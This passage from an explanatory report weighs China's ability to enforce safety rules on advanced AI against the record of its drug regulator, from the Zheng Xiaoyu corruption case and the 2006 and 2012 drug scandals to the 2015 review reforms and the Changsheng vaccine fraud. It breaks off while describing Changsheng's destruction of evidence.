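# China's capacity to enforce safety rules on advanced AI, judged from its record with medicines

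## What does it take to enforce a safety rule in China?

China has some of the world's earliest binding national rules on artificial intelligence, although it still has no single AI law. The first rules covered recommendation algorithms, synthetic images and chatbots, and by 2026 they also covered AI agents and companion apps, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the lead regulator of AI services, drafted most of the rules. More are coming, and observers disagree about how firmly the state can apply them to advanced AI (also called frontier AI), meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the agents built on them.

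Enforcing a safety rule takes both the will to apply it and the ability to do so. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, reports that foreign analysts often treat China's AI rules as worthless because Xi Jinping and the Communist Party can ignore them whenever they like. Sheehan grants that this argument has some basis, but he replies that the specific requirements still change how companies build their products, and that officials learn how to regulate by doing it. The argument also addresses only the state's will to apply its rules, not its ability.

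### Able and willing

Enforcement capacity is a state's ability to detect breaches of a rule, punish them and get them corrected. Political will is its wish to do so. When a company breaks a rule and nothing happens, outsiders can't tell from that alone whether the state lacks capacity or will. Political will can form within a week, after a scandal or a statement from the top leadership, but inspectors, laboratories and reliable records take years to build.

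Enforcing a safety rule takes more than money and staff. In *Clean Air at What Cost?*, the Oxford political scientist Denise van der Kamp shows that China hired more and more environmental officials and put automatic emission meters on its major industrial polluters. The central government also had the will to act, but it could not rely on local officials to apply ordinary pollution law. She traces this failure to its weak control over the bureaucracy. Enforcement therefore requires both a test that works and a lower-level official who will use it against a large local employer.

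### Five steps from rule to correction

Enforcement of a safety rule runs through five steps, and each can fail in its own way.

1. **A rule.** Someone has to write down a duty and attach a penalty to it. This step fails when no text covers the danger, when the text has no legal force, or when nobody can comply. The CAC's draft on generative AI of April 2023 ran into the last problem. It would have obliged providers to make their systems' output "true and accurate", which, as Sheehan pointed out, no developer of language models knew how to do. The final version was much milder.

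2. **A gate before market.** Officials check the product before the public can get it. For a drug the gate is pre-market approval, an official permission to sell. For a public generative AI service it is filing (*beian*), a registration with the authorities that includes a security assessment before launch. A gate fails when products can go round it or when the gatekeepers cannot judge what companies show them. Developers who register an algorithm in China write their own security assessment, and CAC officials reportedly understood little of the technical detail when they first met AI companies to discuss the filings.

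3. **Detection.** After launch somebody has to find the breach, through an inspection, a test, a complaint or a leak. Detection fails when inspectors are few, when a company knows they are coming, or when local officials look away. It also has to produce proof. Under the National People's Congress's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021), an agency may not punish anyone on unclear facts. It also loses the power to punish a breach that it has not discovered within two years, or five where the breach has done harm and touches life, health or financial security.

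4. **Sanction.** The same law offers warnings, fines, confiscation, loss of licence, closure and detention. This step fails when the penalty is too small to matter or when an official lets a favoured firm off. Some leniency is lawful: an agency must waive the penalty for a minor breach that the offender quickly puts right and that harmed nobody.

5. **Correction.** Along with the penalty, the agency must order the offender to fix the breach. Correction fails when the company pays and carries on, or when the product is already out of reach. A regulator can pull a bad batch of vaccine out of clinics. Nobody can pull back an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run.

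The gate matters more than the other steps. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there are 100 dangerous products and that every step after the rule works half the time. Without a gate, inspectors find 50 of the products, officials punish the makers of 25, and 12 or 13 are corrected. With a gate that stops half of the products at the start, about 56 are either stopped or corrected. The products that the gate stops also never reach a user, whereas correction usually comes after somebody has been exposed.

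### Which documents can punish anyone

The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks the country's rules. Laws from the congress (the national legislature) stand above regulations from the State Council (the cabinet), and both stand above the rules of individual ministries. The penalty law sets which punishments rules of each rank can create.

| Rank | Who issues it | Penalties it can create | Example for AI |
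|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Any; only a law can create detention | Cybersecurity Law |
| Administrative regulation | State Council | Any except detention | Regulation on Network Data Security Management |
| Departmental measure | Ministries, the CAC | Warnings, public criticism and small fines, unless a higher text already sets more | Interim Measures on generative AI services |
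| National standard | Standardisation Administration of China | None of its own; "GB" standards bind, "GB/T" standards only recommend | Labelling standard GB 45438-2025 |
| Guidance | Any agency or committee | None | AI Safety Governance Framework |

The "small" fines in the third row are negligible for a company training frontier models. The State Council's *国务院关于进一步贯彻实施《中华人民共和国行政处罚法》的通知* (2021), a notice on carrying out the Administrative Penalty Law, limits them. Where no law or State Council regulation covers a matter, a departmental measure can set a fine of at most 100,000 yuan (about US$14,000), or 200,000 yuan if the breach endangers life, health or financial security and has done harm. Higher fines need the State Council's approval.

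This matters for AI because much of the Chinese framework consists of departmental measures. The generative AI measures get round the ceiling by relying on duties that already exist in the statutes on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. A new kind of duty, such as a test for signs that a model could escape its operators' control, would need its own basis in a higher-level text, because the Legislation Law bars ministries from adding obligations without one. One candidate is the Cybersecurity Law's new article on AI, which took effect in January 2026, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. Legal 500 treats that article as a basis for later AI rules, though the article itself contains no detailed obligations.

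None of this stops the central government when it is determined to act. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China's Cyber Super-Regulator* (2022) recounts how, in July 2021, the CAC opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company DiDi two days after DiDi had raised US$4.4 billion in New York. The review rules did not appear to cover foreign share sales at the time, but eight days later the CAC published a draft that did. A year later it fined DiDi US$1.2 billion under the three statutes and withheld the full decision on national security grounds. The case was a strong display of power over a single company, but much weaker as enforcement of a rule, because other companies could not tell from it what they had to do.

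### Who does the enforcing

The Communist Party stands above all the regulators, and the CAC is closer to it than most. Ministries answer to the State Council, but the CAC is a Party body that also has a state name. Its Party name is the office of a commission on cyberspace, and a 2018 report on a Party conference named Xi Jinping as the commission's chair. The CAC publishes no organisation chart, budget or annual disclosure report, and DigiChina found no lawsuit against it at the central level. Sheehan describes it as a hub of AI policy that drafts rules and then brings in rival ministries as co-signatories.

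One of those ministries, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), both promotes and regulates the technology industry. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes most AI safety standards and wrote the AI Safety Governance Framework in the last row of the table. The National Medical Products Administration (NMPA) has regulated drugs and medical devices since 2018, when it replaced the CFDA, which had replaced the SFDA.

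Lower levels of government impose most penalties. Under the penalty law, a local government agency at county level or above, where the breach happened, enforces the rules by default. The CAC has its own local counterparts; a chart in Alsabah's *Information control 2.0* (2016) showed 31 at provincial level. Their approaches vary. During the CAC's latest national drive against AI misuse, officials in Beijing pressed platforms to improve their content filters while those in Shanghai pushed them to audit themselves, according to Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026).

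Local officials who depend on firms for growth and revenue have a strong reason to shield them from enforcement, a habit known as local protectionism. In one northern county that van der Kamp visited, a crackdown on cement plants eliminated 90% of a township's tax revenue and more than half of its jobs. *Regularized Campaigns as a New Institution for Effective Governance*, a study that drew on confidential government data about individual firms, found that firms with more economic influence broke more pollution standards and received fewer penalties.

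In 2016 Beijing began to move environmental enforcement from county to city level to weaken local influence over it. *Curbing Elite Capture or Enhancing Resources?* examines this reform. But local dependence on revenue can also lead to excessive enforcement. Greitens (2025) describes officials who make up budget shortfalls with exaggerated or invented fines, some of them on companies outside their own territory, and a national drive to stop the practice. The State Council had already banned quotas for fines in 2021. It has since issued regulations on supervising law enforcement (Xinhua, *China issues regulations on supervision over administrative law enforcement*, 2025), which took effect in February 2026. The number of penalties in a Chinese province may therefore be a poor guide to compliance or vigilance, because protection of local industry can lower it and budget shortfalls can raise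 it.

### Campaigns

When routine inspection fails, Chinese leaders often order short, intense enforcement campaigns. *The Campaign Enforcement Style* (2016) describes long periods of lax enforcement, when inspections are few and regulated firms have much influence, followed by bursts of inspections and tough sanctions under central supervision, sometimes after a scandal. According to the chapter, Western governments run enforcement campaigns too.

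Linyi, a city in Shandong province, went through a burst of enforcement in 2015. In February the environment ministry summoned the mayor after inspectors had found major violations at 13 of the city's 15 largest companies. Five days later the city ordered 57 of its largest factories to stop production, and it cut off the power to a whole industrial park at midnight. Factories that inspectors had certified as compliant had to close as well. Over the following weeks 412 more received orders to reduce output. Fine-particle pollution fell by 25% between January and May. A senior local official estimated that the campaign led to the loss of 60,000 jobs and 100 billion yuan in defaulted loans. A looming debt crisis forced the city to lift the production ban after some months.

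Linyi skipped detection, one of the five steps. A city that shuts everything doesn't need to know who broke the rule, and its superiors can check from a distance that the order was carried out. Van der Kamp calls this "blunt force" regulation and sees it as a sign of weakness for that reason. This approach also weakens correction. She reports that months after such drives, officials went back to protecting firms and pollution returned to its earlier level.

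More encouragingly, *Regularized Campaigns* found that once central inspections became regular, the gap between influential firms and the rest narrowed and stayed narrower between inspections. Both results could hold if firms and officials respond more to the expectation of another visit than to the severity of the last one. In that case, repeated AI campaigns would be better evidence of capacity than a single one, which would show little. The State Council told agencies in 2021 to avoid campaign-style enforcement altogether, but they still use it.

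### Why medicines

Scholars' best evidence on Chinese enforcement comes from pollution, but pollution is a poor model for AI in one respect. Officials check public chatbots before release, as they do new drugs, but they do not check a factory's smoke before it reaches the public.

Medicines resemble advanced AI in other ways. Both are technical products whose buyers can't judge safety by looking, so someone competent has to test them. Both come from industries that the government wants to grow and that local officials have reason to protect. The same state enforces the rules for both, under the same penalty law and often at the same local level. In Chongqing, for instance, the city's drug bureau and the district and county market regulators impose the penalties for breaches of drug and device rules, according to the Chongqing Administration for Market Regulation's *重庆市市场监督管理行政处罚裁量基准* (2023).

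Medicines also help to separate capacity from will. The State Council's 2021 notice listed food and drugs first among the fields where agencies should enforce harder, and officials who let bad medicine through face an angry public. Where enforcement still falls short in a field the leadership cares about this much, lack of will is a less likely explanation, so the shortfall is better evidence of limited capacity. China also has decades of figures on drug regulation, covering several public scandals and the rebuilding of the regulator.

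## How did China's drug regulator fail, and how was it rebuilt?

China has had a single national drug regulator since 1998. Premier Zhu Rongji created it by merging the health ministry's drug bureau, which approved medicines, with parts of the State Pharmaceutical Administration, a body left over from central planning that looked after the drug industry. The new agency took the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as its model. It became the State Food and Drug Administration (SFDA) in 2003, when it gained a role in food safety. The reformers hoped a stricter regulator would also help Chinese drug companies upgrade, according to *Regulatory Learning and Its Discontents in China* (Yang, 2013).

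The regulator's first commissioner, Zheng Xiaoyu, had run a drug company in Hangzhou, and friends in the industry had paid for his lobbying when he wanted to head the State Pharmaceutical Administration. Yang's account of his years in office relies on Chinese press reports from 2007, when the state had already turned against him, so it may put too much of the blame on him. But the approval figures show a serious failure regardless of who was in charge.

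### Approval without review

Before the agency existed, each province could approve drugs by its own standards, which it kept secret and often set low to help local firms. Zheng took this power back in 1999. The agency then had to check the locally approved drugs against the national standard and cancel the approvals of those that fell short. It had 120 authorised staff at headquarters, and the office in charge of the checks had fewer than 20. In one three-month period, the agency certified 147,900 drugs. If that office did all the work, each person certified more than 100 drugs every working day, or one about every four minutes.

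Under pressure from companies and provincial governments, the agency had turned local approvals into national ones. Some firms exploited this process. A company in Jilin province paid about 8 million yuan in bribes for the confidential production files that the provinces had sent to Beijing. It then bribed provincial officials for backdated local approvals and obtained national approvals for more than 200 products on which it had done no research.

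The SFDA reviewed new applications little better. In 2004 it handled 10,009 of them, or more than 38 every working day. The US FDA's drug centre, with a staff of over 1,700, approved 78 new drugs and 321 generics (copies of existing medicines) in 2002. Many of the "new" Chinese drugs were altered versions of existing ones. The state planning agency capped the prices of common medicines, so companies would turn a tablet into an injection, or add a harmless ingredient, to get a new approval and more freedom to set the price. This made the mass approvals somewhat less dangerous than they look, because officials knew that most of the underlying drugs had already passed tests abroad. An industry veteran told the Chinese press that the agency might not have dared to rush the approval of a truly new drug.

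To guard against corruption, Zheng had set up a pool of 591 outside experts in December 1998. Seven or eight of them, chosen at random, were to review each application. But the experts met in a hotel, saw only the paperwork and never visited the applicant, so they couldn't tell whether the data were real. Officials could discard an unfavourable opinion or ask someone else for a better one, and some of the experts took bribes too. The gate before market, one of the five steps from rule to correction, failed here because the agency had too few reviewers and nobody stopped officials from selling approvals.

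### Factory certificates

The agency's drive to raise factory standards failed in a similar way. Good Manufacturing Practice (GMP) is an international set of standards for how a drug plant equips itself, controls production and keeps records. Certification was voluntary at first, and about 1,000 firms passed between 1999 and 2002. In August 2001 Zheng ordered every manufacturer to comply by 1 July 2004 or stop production. Companies and local governments protested loudly. Zheng kept the deadline, but in 2003 he handed certification to the provincial drug administrations without training their staff properly or giving them a common procedure. The provincial administrations had strong reasons to pass their own firms, and they certified nearly 5,000 in about a year.

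The drive left most of the industry with better equipment. A survey of more than 140 certified firms found that they had spent an average of 31 million yuan each (about US$3.7 million). But the inspectors paid much more attention to the machines than to how people ran them. Some companies invented data for more than half a year of production forms. Zheng implied in speeches that the drive had closed over 4,000 firms, but China had 6,984 drug companies in 1998 and still had more than 6,600 in early 2007.

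### The fall of Zheng Xiaoyu

Whistle-blowers had been reporting fraud for years. Gao Chun, a researcher at a drug company in Hunan province, went to the agency and its predecessor 35 times between 1995 and 2003. Staff threatened him with custody. He sued the agency for inaction, and in 2004 a Beijing court decided that it had no jurisdiction. Zhang Zhijian, a researcher in Hainan, reposted an online essay in 2006 about dealings between a local drug company and SFDA officials. Police and prosecutors held him for almost ten months for defaming the company. Detection failed in these cases because the officials who received the information did not want to use it.

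That changed in March 2006, when the Communist Party's discipline commission replaced its resident inspector at the SFDA. The commission keeps an inspector in each government agency, and the one at the SFDA had long since become an insider. His replacement, Qu Shuhui, came from the Supreme People's Court. The first arrests encouraged others to talk, and her team received 886 letters and visits from informants in the first half of 2006.

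Prosecutors charged Zheng with taking about 6.5 million yuan in bribes, mostly through his wife and son and in return for drug approvals. Two of his former secretaries, who headed the drug and device registration bureaus, also went on trial. A Beijing court sentenced Zheng to death on 29 May 2007 (China Daily, *Former drug head sentenced to death*, 2007), and the state executed him on 10 July (BMJ, *In Brief*, 2007). Six medicines the agency approved under him turned out to be fake, the Taipei Times (2007) reported, citing Chinese state media.

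Execution is the harshest possible sanction, but Zheng's came after years of harm and corrected nothing by itself. His successors had to deal with about 150,000 old approvals, most of the country's drug registrations, that the authorities had granted without adequate data.

### Two fatal medicines in 2006

Two medicines from licensed Chinese companies killed patients in 2006. Qiqihar No. 2 Pharmaceutical, in Heilongjiang province, made the first. The company held a national certificate for good manufacturing practice, according to the Partnership for Safe Medicines' *Trial of Pharmaceutical Company Exposes Counterfeit Medicine Production* (2007). In 2005 it ordered a tonne of propylene glycol, an ingredient in one of its injections, from Wang Guiping, a dealer who had forged his business licence. He instead delivered diethylene glycol, an industrial chemical that destroys the kidneys.

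Drug authorities in Guangdong, at the other end of the country, reported on 3 May 2006 that patients who had received the injection were suffering kidney failure. China Daily's *Official sacked over fake drug case in Heilongjiang* (2006) put the deaths at 11 and reported that the factory's buyer and quality inspector had missed the switch. But the courts later found that the chemical had failed the factory's own test and that the company had falsified a report so that it could use it, according to the Global Health and Human Rights Database's *People’s Procuratorate of Taizhou City, Jiangsu Province v. Wang Guiping*, a summary of the 2008 appeal ruling. Fourteen patients died, and Wang received a life sentence.

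The other medicine was Xinfu, an antibiotic injection from a company in Anhui province. The company was supposed to sterilise it at 105°C for 30 minutes, but heated it for only one to four minutes, at a lower temperature and in overloaded cabinets. Nearly three weeks after the first report of harm on 27 July, China Daily's *Improper disinfection blamed for antibiotic-related deaths* (2006) reported that the company had sold more than 3.18 million bottles in 26 provinces. Officials had recovered or sealed about 1.8 million of these, or were bringing them back, but could not account for the other roughly 1.4 million, many of which patients had presumably already used. The drug had killed at least six people by then, and the count later rose to seven.

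Both makers were qualified companies that sold through legal channels, as China Daily pointed out. Regulators had let them into the market, but no inspector noticed what they were doing afterwards, and the problems came to light only after patients fell ill.

### Tougher inspectors, the same small review office

In September 2006 the SFDA sent inspectors without warning to 35 drug factories, a practice Chinese drug regulators call a flight inspection. It revoked the GMP certificates of 15 companies, ordered another 13 to fix defects, and put the applications of seven more on hold, according to The Pharma Letter's *China's SFDA revokes 15 GMP certificates*. Those figures add up to 35, so apparently no factory passed. The SFDA may have picked the plants it trusted least. Still, during its whole 18-month drive in 2006–07 it cancelled only 157 of roughly 6,000 certificates.

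The central government then spent 3.7 billion yuan on food and drug regulation in 2006–07, compared with about 2.85 billion in the previous eight years together. By the end of 2007, some 1,300 inspectors were posted at the factories with the riskiest products, such as vaccines and blood products, and they had to move every two years to make them harder to bribe. The agency also began assigning different officials to accept, assess and decide each application.

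Yang found the new commissioner, Shao Mingli, much more willing to resist pressure. Makers of prepared herbal medicines had until January 2008 to get GMP certificates, and Shao refused to extend the deadline even though only 300 of 1,100 had them by the end of 2007. In 2007 a leukaemia drug from Hualian, part of the Shanghai Pharmaceutical Group, seriously harmed nearly 200 patients. The group blamed side effects, but investigators found that the factory had contaminated the drug with another cancer medicine and that managers had covered it up. Shanghai's regulator then revoked Hualian's production licence and all 119 of its drug approvals. So local officials will sometimes punish a big local company, at least when Beijing's investigators are involved.

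### The capsules of 2012

The tougher regime missed a widespread problem. In April 2012 China Central Television, the state broadcaster, reported that several companies were making drug capsules from industrial gelatine, which came from leather scraps and contained chromium, a toxic metal. In the first tests, 23 of 42 batches of medicine had too much chromium (Li, *Unsafe Capsules*, 2012). Police seized 77 million capsules within days. A nationwide inspection then found 254 companies with unsafe capsules, 12.7% of the total, and excess chromium in 5.8% of the drugs tested, according to China Daily's *76 officials punished in medicine capsule scandal* (2012).

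This time the rule itself had a gap. According to a researcher under the health ministry, quoted by the state news agency, the authorities only had to check a drug's active ingredients before it went on sale, and nobody was checking the shell. Inspectors also failed to find the gelatine before journalists did. There was also some crude local protection. Pharmaceutical Processing World's *China Detains 54 in Latest Tainted Drug Scandal* (2012) reported that police in Hebei province had arrested a township official for allegedly ordering people to burn down a capsule factory.

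The state moved fast once the order came from above. Inspectors visited 236 capsule makers, stopped production at 42 and revoked seven licences, and laboratories tested 11,561 batches of drugs, according to *Toxic Capsules Help the Medicine Go down in China* (CHEManager, 2012). From 1 May companies had to test every batch of capsules they bought, and local regulators had to verify the results, according to *Companies ordered to improve testing* (Shan, 2012). Seventy-six local officials were punished, and a court in Zhejiang province jailed seven people for up to 11 years.

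So China had enough inspectors and laboratories to check the capsule supply in about a month, but it had not used them for this before the broadcast. The problem was also not fixed everywhere. In August 2012 the SFDA announced that no capsule medicines sold since 1 May contained excess chromium. Two years later, the South China Morning Post's *90 million pill capsules laced with toxic metal are sold in China* reported that police in Zhejiang were tracking down another 90 million tainted capsules.

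### Why it kept happening

Yang does not blame the failures on corruption alone, although it is the obvious explanation and Zheng's case seems to prove it. He thinks the reforms were the right ones but went wrong in similar ways, because Zheng set ambitious deadlines without the staff to meet them and then lowered the standards so that he could declare success. The US Congress watches the FDA closely, whereas neither the State Council nor the National People's Congress watched Zheng much. Yang's account fits the 147,900 approvals and the factory certificates very well. It does not fit what happened in 2012 well, because by then Zheng was dead, his bureau chiefs were gone and the agency had introduced rules against bribery.

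Split authority may also have contributed to the failure. *Food Safety and the Development of Regulatory Institutions in China* (Tam and Yang, 2005) describes a case in which fake milk powder killed at least 12 babies in and around the city of Fuyang. The retail market regulator there received complaints from May 2003, but the city did nothing until late December, after press reports. One local bureau had a list of bad brands but did not share it with the bureau searching the shops, which it billed 382,000 yuan for laboratory tests. At least six national bodies had a role in food safety, and each could blame another.

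Medicines are a good test of this theory because the 1998 merger had put most drug regulation under one agency. The merger ended much of the rivalry, but approvals got worse. With fewer rivals, Zheng had fewer people who could check him. Split authority did matter where the drug regulator's work met that of other agencies. Wang Guiping traded using forged business papers, which fell under the commerce authorities, and investigators blamed both the commerce authorities and the drug regulator.

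Local protectionism fits more of the cases. Provinces set low standards for their own firms and then gave them GMP certification. In a talk at Singapore Management University that covered the Zheng case, Yang said that every city and county wants its companies to create jobs. Protectionism also fits how the cases came to light, since the company's home regulator did not make the discovery in any of them. The Qiqihar poisoning was discovered in Guangdong, which had victims but no factory to protect, and the capsules and the milk powder became national scandals through state television.

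John Yasuda, a political scientist who studies Chinese food safety, thinks these explanations miss the root problem, which is scale. Yasuda (2015), *Why Food Safety Fails in China*, points to a vast number of producers, an unwieldy bureaucracy and a huge territory. He told an interviewer, in Levitt's *China’s top-down food safety system is failing*, that many officials and producers do try to make food safe but struggle to combine their efforts into one system. Aviation supports his argument, because China has far fewer airlines than farms. In Asterisk's *China’s Policy Failures*, he describes how quickly the airlines improved their safety record, with the regulator getting help from Boeing, Airbus and the airlines themselves.

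Drugs fall between the two, with thousands of companies. Scale explains the failures of factory oversight quite well, since inspectors have to visit each factory. It explains the failures of review less well, because review happens on paper in one place, and an agency can hire more reviewers or discourage bad applications. The agency also partly caused the high number of applications by approving them so easily.

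Two more causes lasted throughout the period. One was a double mandate to both promote the industry and police it. The State Pharmaceutical Administration had been the industry's steward, and Zheng brought that outlook to the new agency. Other parts of government also weakened safety unintentionally. Price caps encouraged companies to pass off existing drugs as new, and China's pharmaceutical industry association argued that provinces were setting prices in drug tenders so low that quality suffered. The association had an interest in higher prices, but the use of gelatine made from leather scraps is consistent with extreme cost-cutting. *Policy learning in governing complex technologies*, a study of stem cell therapy, found a similar pattern, with central departments alternating between developing the field and restraining it.

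The other is the shortage of qualified staff. It explains the failures of review better than anything else, because even honest officials could not have examined 10,009 applications a year properly. Events after 2006 support this explanation. The agency became more honest, but its review office stayed small, so a backlog of applications built up.

### The queue

Many companies thought approvals slowed almost to a standstill under Shao. Applicants withdrew 6,441 applications in the first half of 2007, 22% of the total, fearing they would now fail, but the queue still grew. In February 2013 the agency announced reforms to speed up the review of innovative drugs (Zornoza 2013, *China's SFDA Announces Major Reforms to Drug Regulatory Process*). But in 2014 it, by then called the China Food and Drug Administration (CFDA), received 8,868 applications, finished 5,261 and had 18,597 waiting, according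 to *Improving Regulation for Innovation* (Jia, Ma and colleagues 2023). At that pace, clearing the queue would have taken about three and a half years even with no new applications.

Chinese patients got many new drugs late or not at all. Of 291 new drugs that the US FDA approved between 2004 and 2014, only 79 had also won approval in China, on average three years later, according to *Can the accepting foreign clinical data policy improve innovation investment*. Slow review was partly responsible, but rules from 2007 also made foreign companies run a separate trial on Chinese patients.

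### The order of 22 July 2015

On 22 July 2015 the CFDA published a list of 1,622 pending drug applications and told the applicants to check their own clinical trial data. *The appearance and increase in the quantity and proportion*, a study of trial coordinators' fees, sets out the terms. A company that found problems could withdraw its application. If it went ahead and inspectors found that its data were not authentic, the CFDA would refuse all its applications for three years. A hospital that had faked a trial would lose the right to run trials.

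Companies withdrew most of the applications. A withdrawal doesn't prove fraud, because a company with honest results and poor records would also have had reason to do so. But most of these applicants did not expect their evidence to pass an inspection.

Self-reporting had worked badly in 2003 and 2004, when companies filled in their own GMP forms and many of the forms were false. The 2015 order worked better because companies had more to lose by lying than by confessing. A company that confessed lost one application, while one caught lying would lose its whole pipeline for three years. The CFDA had very few inspectors, but it needed only enough to make the threat believable, not enough to inspect all 1,622 trials.

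### Seventy reviewers become 800

In August 2015 the State Council turned the effort into a national programme by issuing Document No. 44, an opinion on reforming the review of drugs and medical devices. The CFDA raised its fees to pay for more staff and better systems, an idea it took from a 1992 US law. A company now had to pay 192,000 yuan (about US$30,000) to apply for a clinical trial of a new drug. The number of reviewers rose from around 70 to about 800 by 2018, according to Jia and colleagues. Higher fees and penalties also discouraged the weak applications that had filled the queue.

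| | Before the reform | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Applications waiting | 22,000 at the peak in September 2015 | About 4,500 from the end of 2017 |
| Reviewers | About 70 in 2015 | About 800 in 2018 |
| Permission to start a clinical trial | The regulator had to say yes | From 2018, no objection within 60 working days counts as a yes |

The queue figures come from *Trends and Characteristics of New Drug Approvals in China, 2011–2021*, which credits the new staff, the data check, priority review for important drugs and simpler procedures with shortening the queue. The regulator decided more than 90% of applications on time in 2018, according to *Review time of oncology drugs and its underlying factors*.

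The last row of the table shows a change in where the regulator is strict. *General characteristics and reasons for the discontinuation of drug clinical trials* describes the old system as strict entry and tolerant exit, because it was hard to get permission for a trial and easy to get the drug on sale afterwards. The new system was meant to make trials easier to start and drugs harder to get approved. It works only if reviewers read each application within the 60 days and object when they should. With 70 reviewers, the regulator would have let almost every application through.

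The reformers also revisited old approvals. In March 2016 the State Council's general office ordered companies to show that their older generics matched the original drug in quality and effect, usually by testing how much of the medicine reaches the blood. Common pills approved before October 2007 had to pass by the end of 2018. Companies that failed would lose their registration, and once three makers of a drug had passed, public purchasers would stop buying it from makers that hadn't. In December 2018 the regulator dropped the fixed deadline for essential medicines. The purchasing rule remained, and it probably did more than the threat to cancel registrations, because hospitals are the main customers. Chinese doctors were still publicly questioning the quality of some generics in 2025, so correcting the approvals of Zheng's time has taken nearly two decades.

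The reforms also let companies other than manufacturers hold a drug's licence. In November 2015 the legislature authorised a pilot scheme in ten provinces and cities that allowed research companies to hold the licence and hire a factory to make the drug. The scheme made the licence holder responsible for the drug. The law extended this to the whole country in 2019.

In June 2017 the CFDA joined the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), where regulators and drug companies agree on common technical standards for testing medicines. Jia and colleagues link its entry to the earlier publication of clear criteria for judging applications. Membership committed China to rules that foreign regulators and companies know well, so outsiders could more easily see when it departed from them.

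### Seventeen years, then three

The agency went 17 years without an adequate review staff, then built one in about three years. Even then, its 800 reviewers were fewer than half as many staff as the US FDA's drug centre had in 2002. Ling Su, who has worked for both regulators, notes in RAPS's *China's Drug Regulation Revolution* that developed countries took more than a century to build their systems. China could go faster because it copied existing methods. A regulator of advanced AI can't do that yet, because there are no settled methods for judging how dangerous a model is.

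The deaths of 2006 and Zheng's execution brought new money and more inspectors, but eight years later the review office still had only about 70 people. The agency's 2013 reform plan did not shorten the review queue. The number of reviewers rose and the queue shrank only after the agency gained the State Council's backing and fee income in 2015.

Industry also had a reason to want this reform. A careful regulator with too few staff approves new drugs slowly, which badly hurts the companies developing them, and by 2015 China had a growing number of such companies. Jia and colleagues compared 109 categories of drugs and found that where approval times had fallen by an extra 227 days, applications for trials of new drugs rose by an extra 68% in 2018–21. About half of the increase came from new firms. For once the double mandate helped the regulator, because the same reviewers served both safety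 and growth. The government presented the reform as a way to promote innovation, and it might not have paid for 700 more reviewers for safety alone.

This evidence shows that decisions became faster, but not that they became better. Jia and colleagues measured applications, trials and share prices, but not how many patients bad drugs harmed. The reform also improved drug approval much more than the inspection of factories, where Xinfu and the Qiqihar injection had gone wrong. Bi Jingquan, the commissioner who led the reform, had to resign in 2018 after a vaccine maker with all the required licences was found to have faked its production records.

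## What changed after the 2018 vaccine scandal?

Bi Jingquan lost his job over fraud at Changchun Changsheng Life Sciences, a vaccine maker in the north-eastern province of Jilin whose parent company traded on the Shenzhen stock exchange. An official at the drug regulator called the company's punishment "the most stringent administrative penalty on record", according to Caixin's *Chinese Vaccine-Maker Fined $1.3 Billion After Scandal*. Less than a year earlier, the authorities had caught the same company selling weak vaccine for infants and barely punished it.

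### The warning of 2016

China had an earlier vaccine scandal in March 2016, when the public learned that a former pharmacist and her daughter in Shandong province had been selling vaccines across much of the country without keeping them cold, which can make a vaccine useless. The government responded within weeks. The State Council's *Regulation on the Administration of Circulation and Vaccination of Vaccines (2016 Revision)* (2016) took effect on 23 April. It changed the rules on distribution and allowed fines of up to five times the value of the vaccines, according to Taylor (2018) in *Asia Regulatory Roundup*.

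This dealt with the part of the system that had just failed, the route from factory to clinic. It did not cover production, where Changsheng had by then been faking records for about two years.

### What Changsheng did

A factory makes this rabies vaccine by growing the virus in cells, purifying it into a bulk liquid, diluting the liquid and filling vials. Each batch of vaccine must come from a single batch of bulk liquid. The national regulator's penalty decision lists how Changsheng broke this rule and others in 748 batches between January 2014 and July 2018. The company blended two or more batches of liquid and made up new batch numbers. It changed the number or production date of 184 batches, giving 118 of them a later date, which lengthened their shelf life. Twelve batches contained expired liquid. The company never tested whether 387 batches could withstand heat. Xinhua's *Investigation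 finds evidence of illegal production of human rabies vaccines* (2018) gives the motive as lower costs and fewer failed batches.

China has an extra check for vaccines. Before selling each batch, the maker needs a certificate from the National Institutes for Food and Drug Control, the state's central drug laboratory. Changsheng Bio-technology's notice to investors, *关于子公司冻干人用狂犬病疫苗（Vero细胞）调查进展的公告* (2018), reproduces an interview in which an official explained that the laboratory tests every batch for safety but only some for effectiveness. The laboratory also reviews the maker's records, but Changsheng's staff destroyed the real ones as soon as a batch had passed the company's checks and sent the laboratory false ones they had written.

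The official added that the laboratory had found nothing wrong with the rabies vaccine Changsheng had sold. That is quite possible, because a blended batch with falsified records can still pass laboratory tests. But it means that the safety check depended on the company's honesty for everything the tests did not cover. The filing system for AI services has a similar weakness.

### The first finding

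Routine testing did catch Changsheng once. In October 2017 the national regulator tested samples from the market and found that a batch of the company's combined infant vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus was too weak. The company stopped making it, and in February 2018 the health authorities arranged repeat vaccinations. Jilin's regulator confiscated 858,840 yuan and fined the company three times that amount, a total of about 3.4 million yuan (US$508,000).

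Taylor dates this penalty to October 2017, but Jilin's regulator did not announce it until 20 July 2018, according to *Vaccine maker involved in new probe* (Yang, 2018) in China Daily. By then Changsheng was already in the news over its rabies vaccine.

The authorities had also missed about half of the weak vaccine. The company had given the batch two numbers. The first covered 252,600 doses, nearly all of which had gone to children. In August 2018, State Council investigators found that the second covered another 247,200. The factory's filling records should have shown this in 2017, unless they had also been falsified.

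It is hard to say why nobody searched further in 2017. The laboratory could detect a weak vaccine, but nobody thoroughly inspected the company that had made it. The regulator may have had too few inspectors, or officials in Jilin may not have wanted to find more at one of the province's best-known companies. National inspectors uncovered the rabies fraud quickly in July 2018, but that doesn't settle the question because a former employee had tipped them off, according to Caixin's *Embattled Chinese Vaccine-Maker One Step Away From Delisting* (2019).

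### From tip-off to punishment

On 10 July, after the inspectors' first visit, which was unannounced, the company replaced the memory cards in its security cameras and threw out hard drives. Police later recovered 60 of the drives, and investigators found both the real and the forged records on the company's computers.

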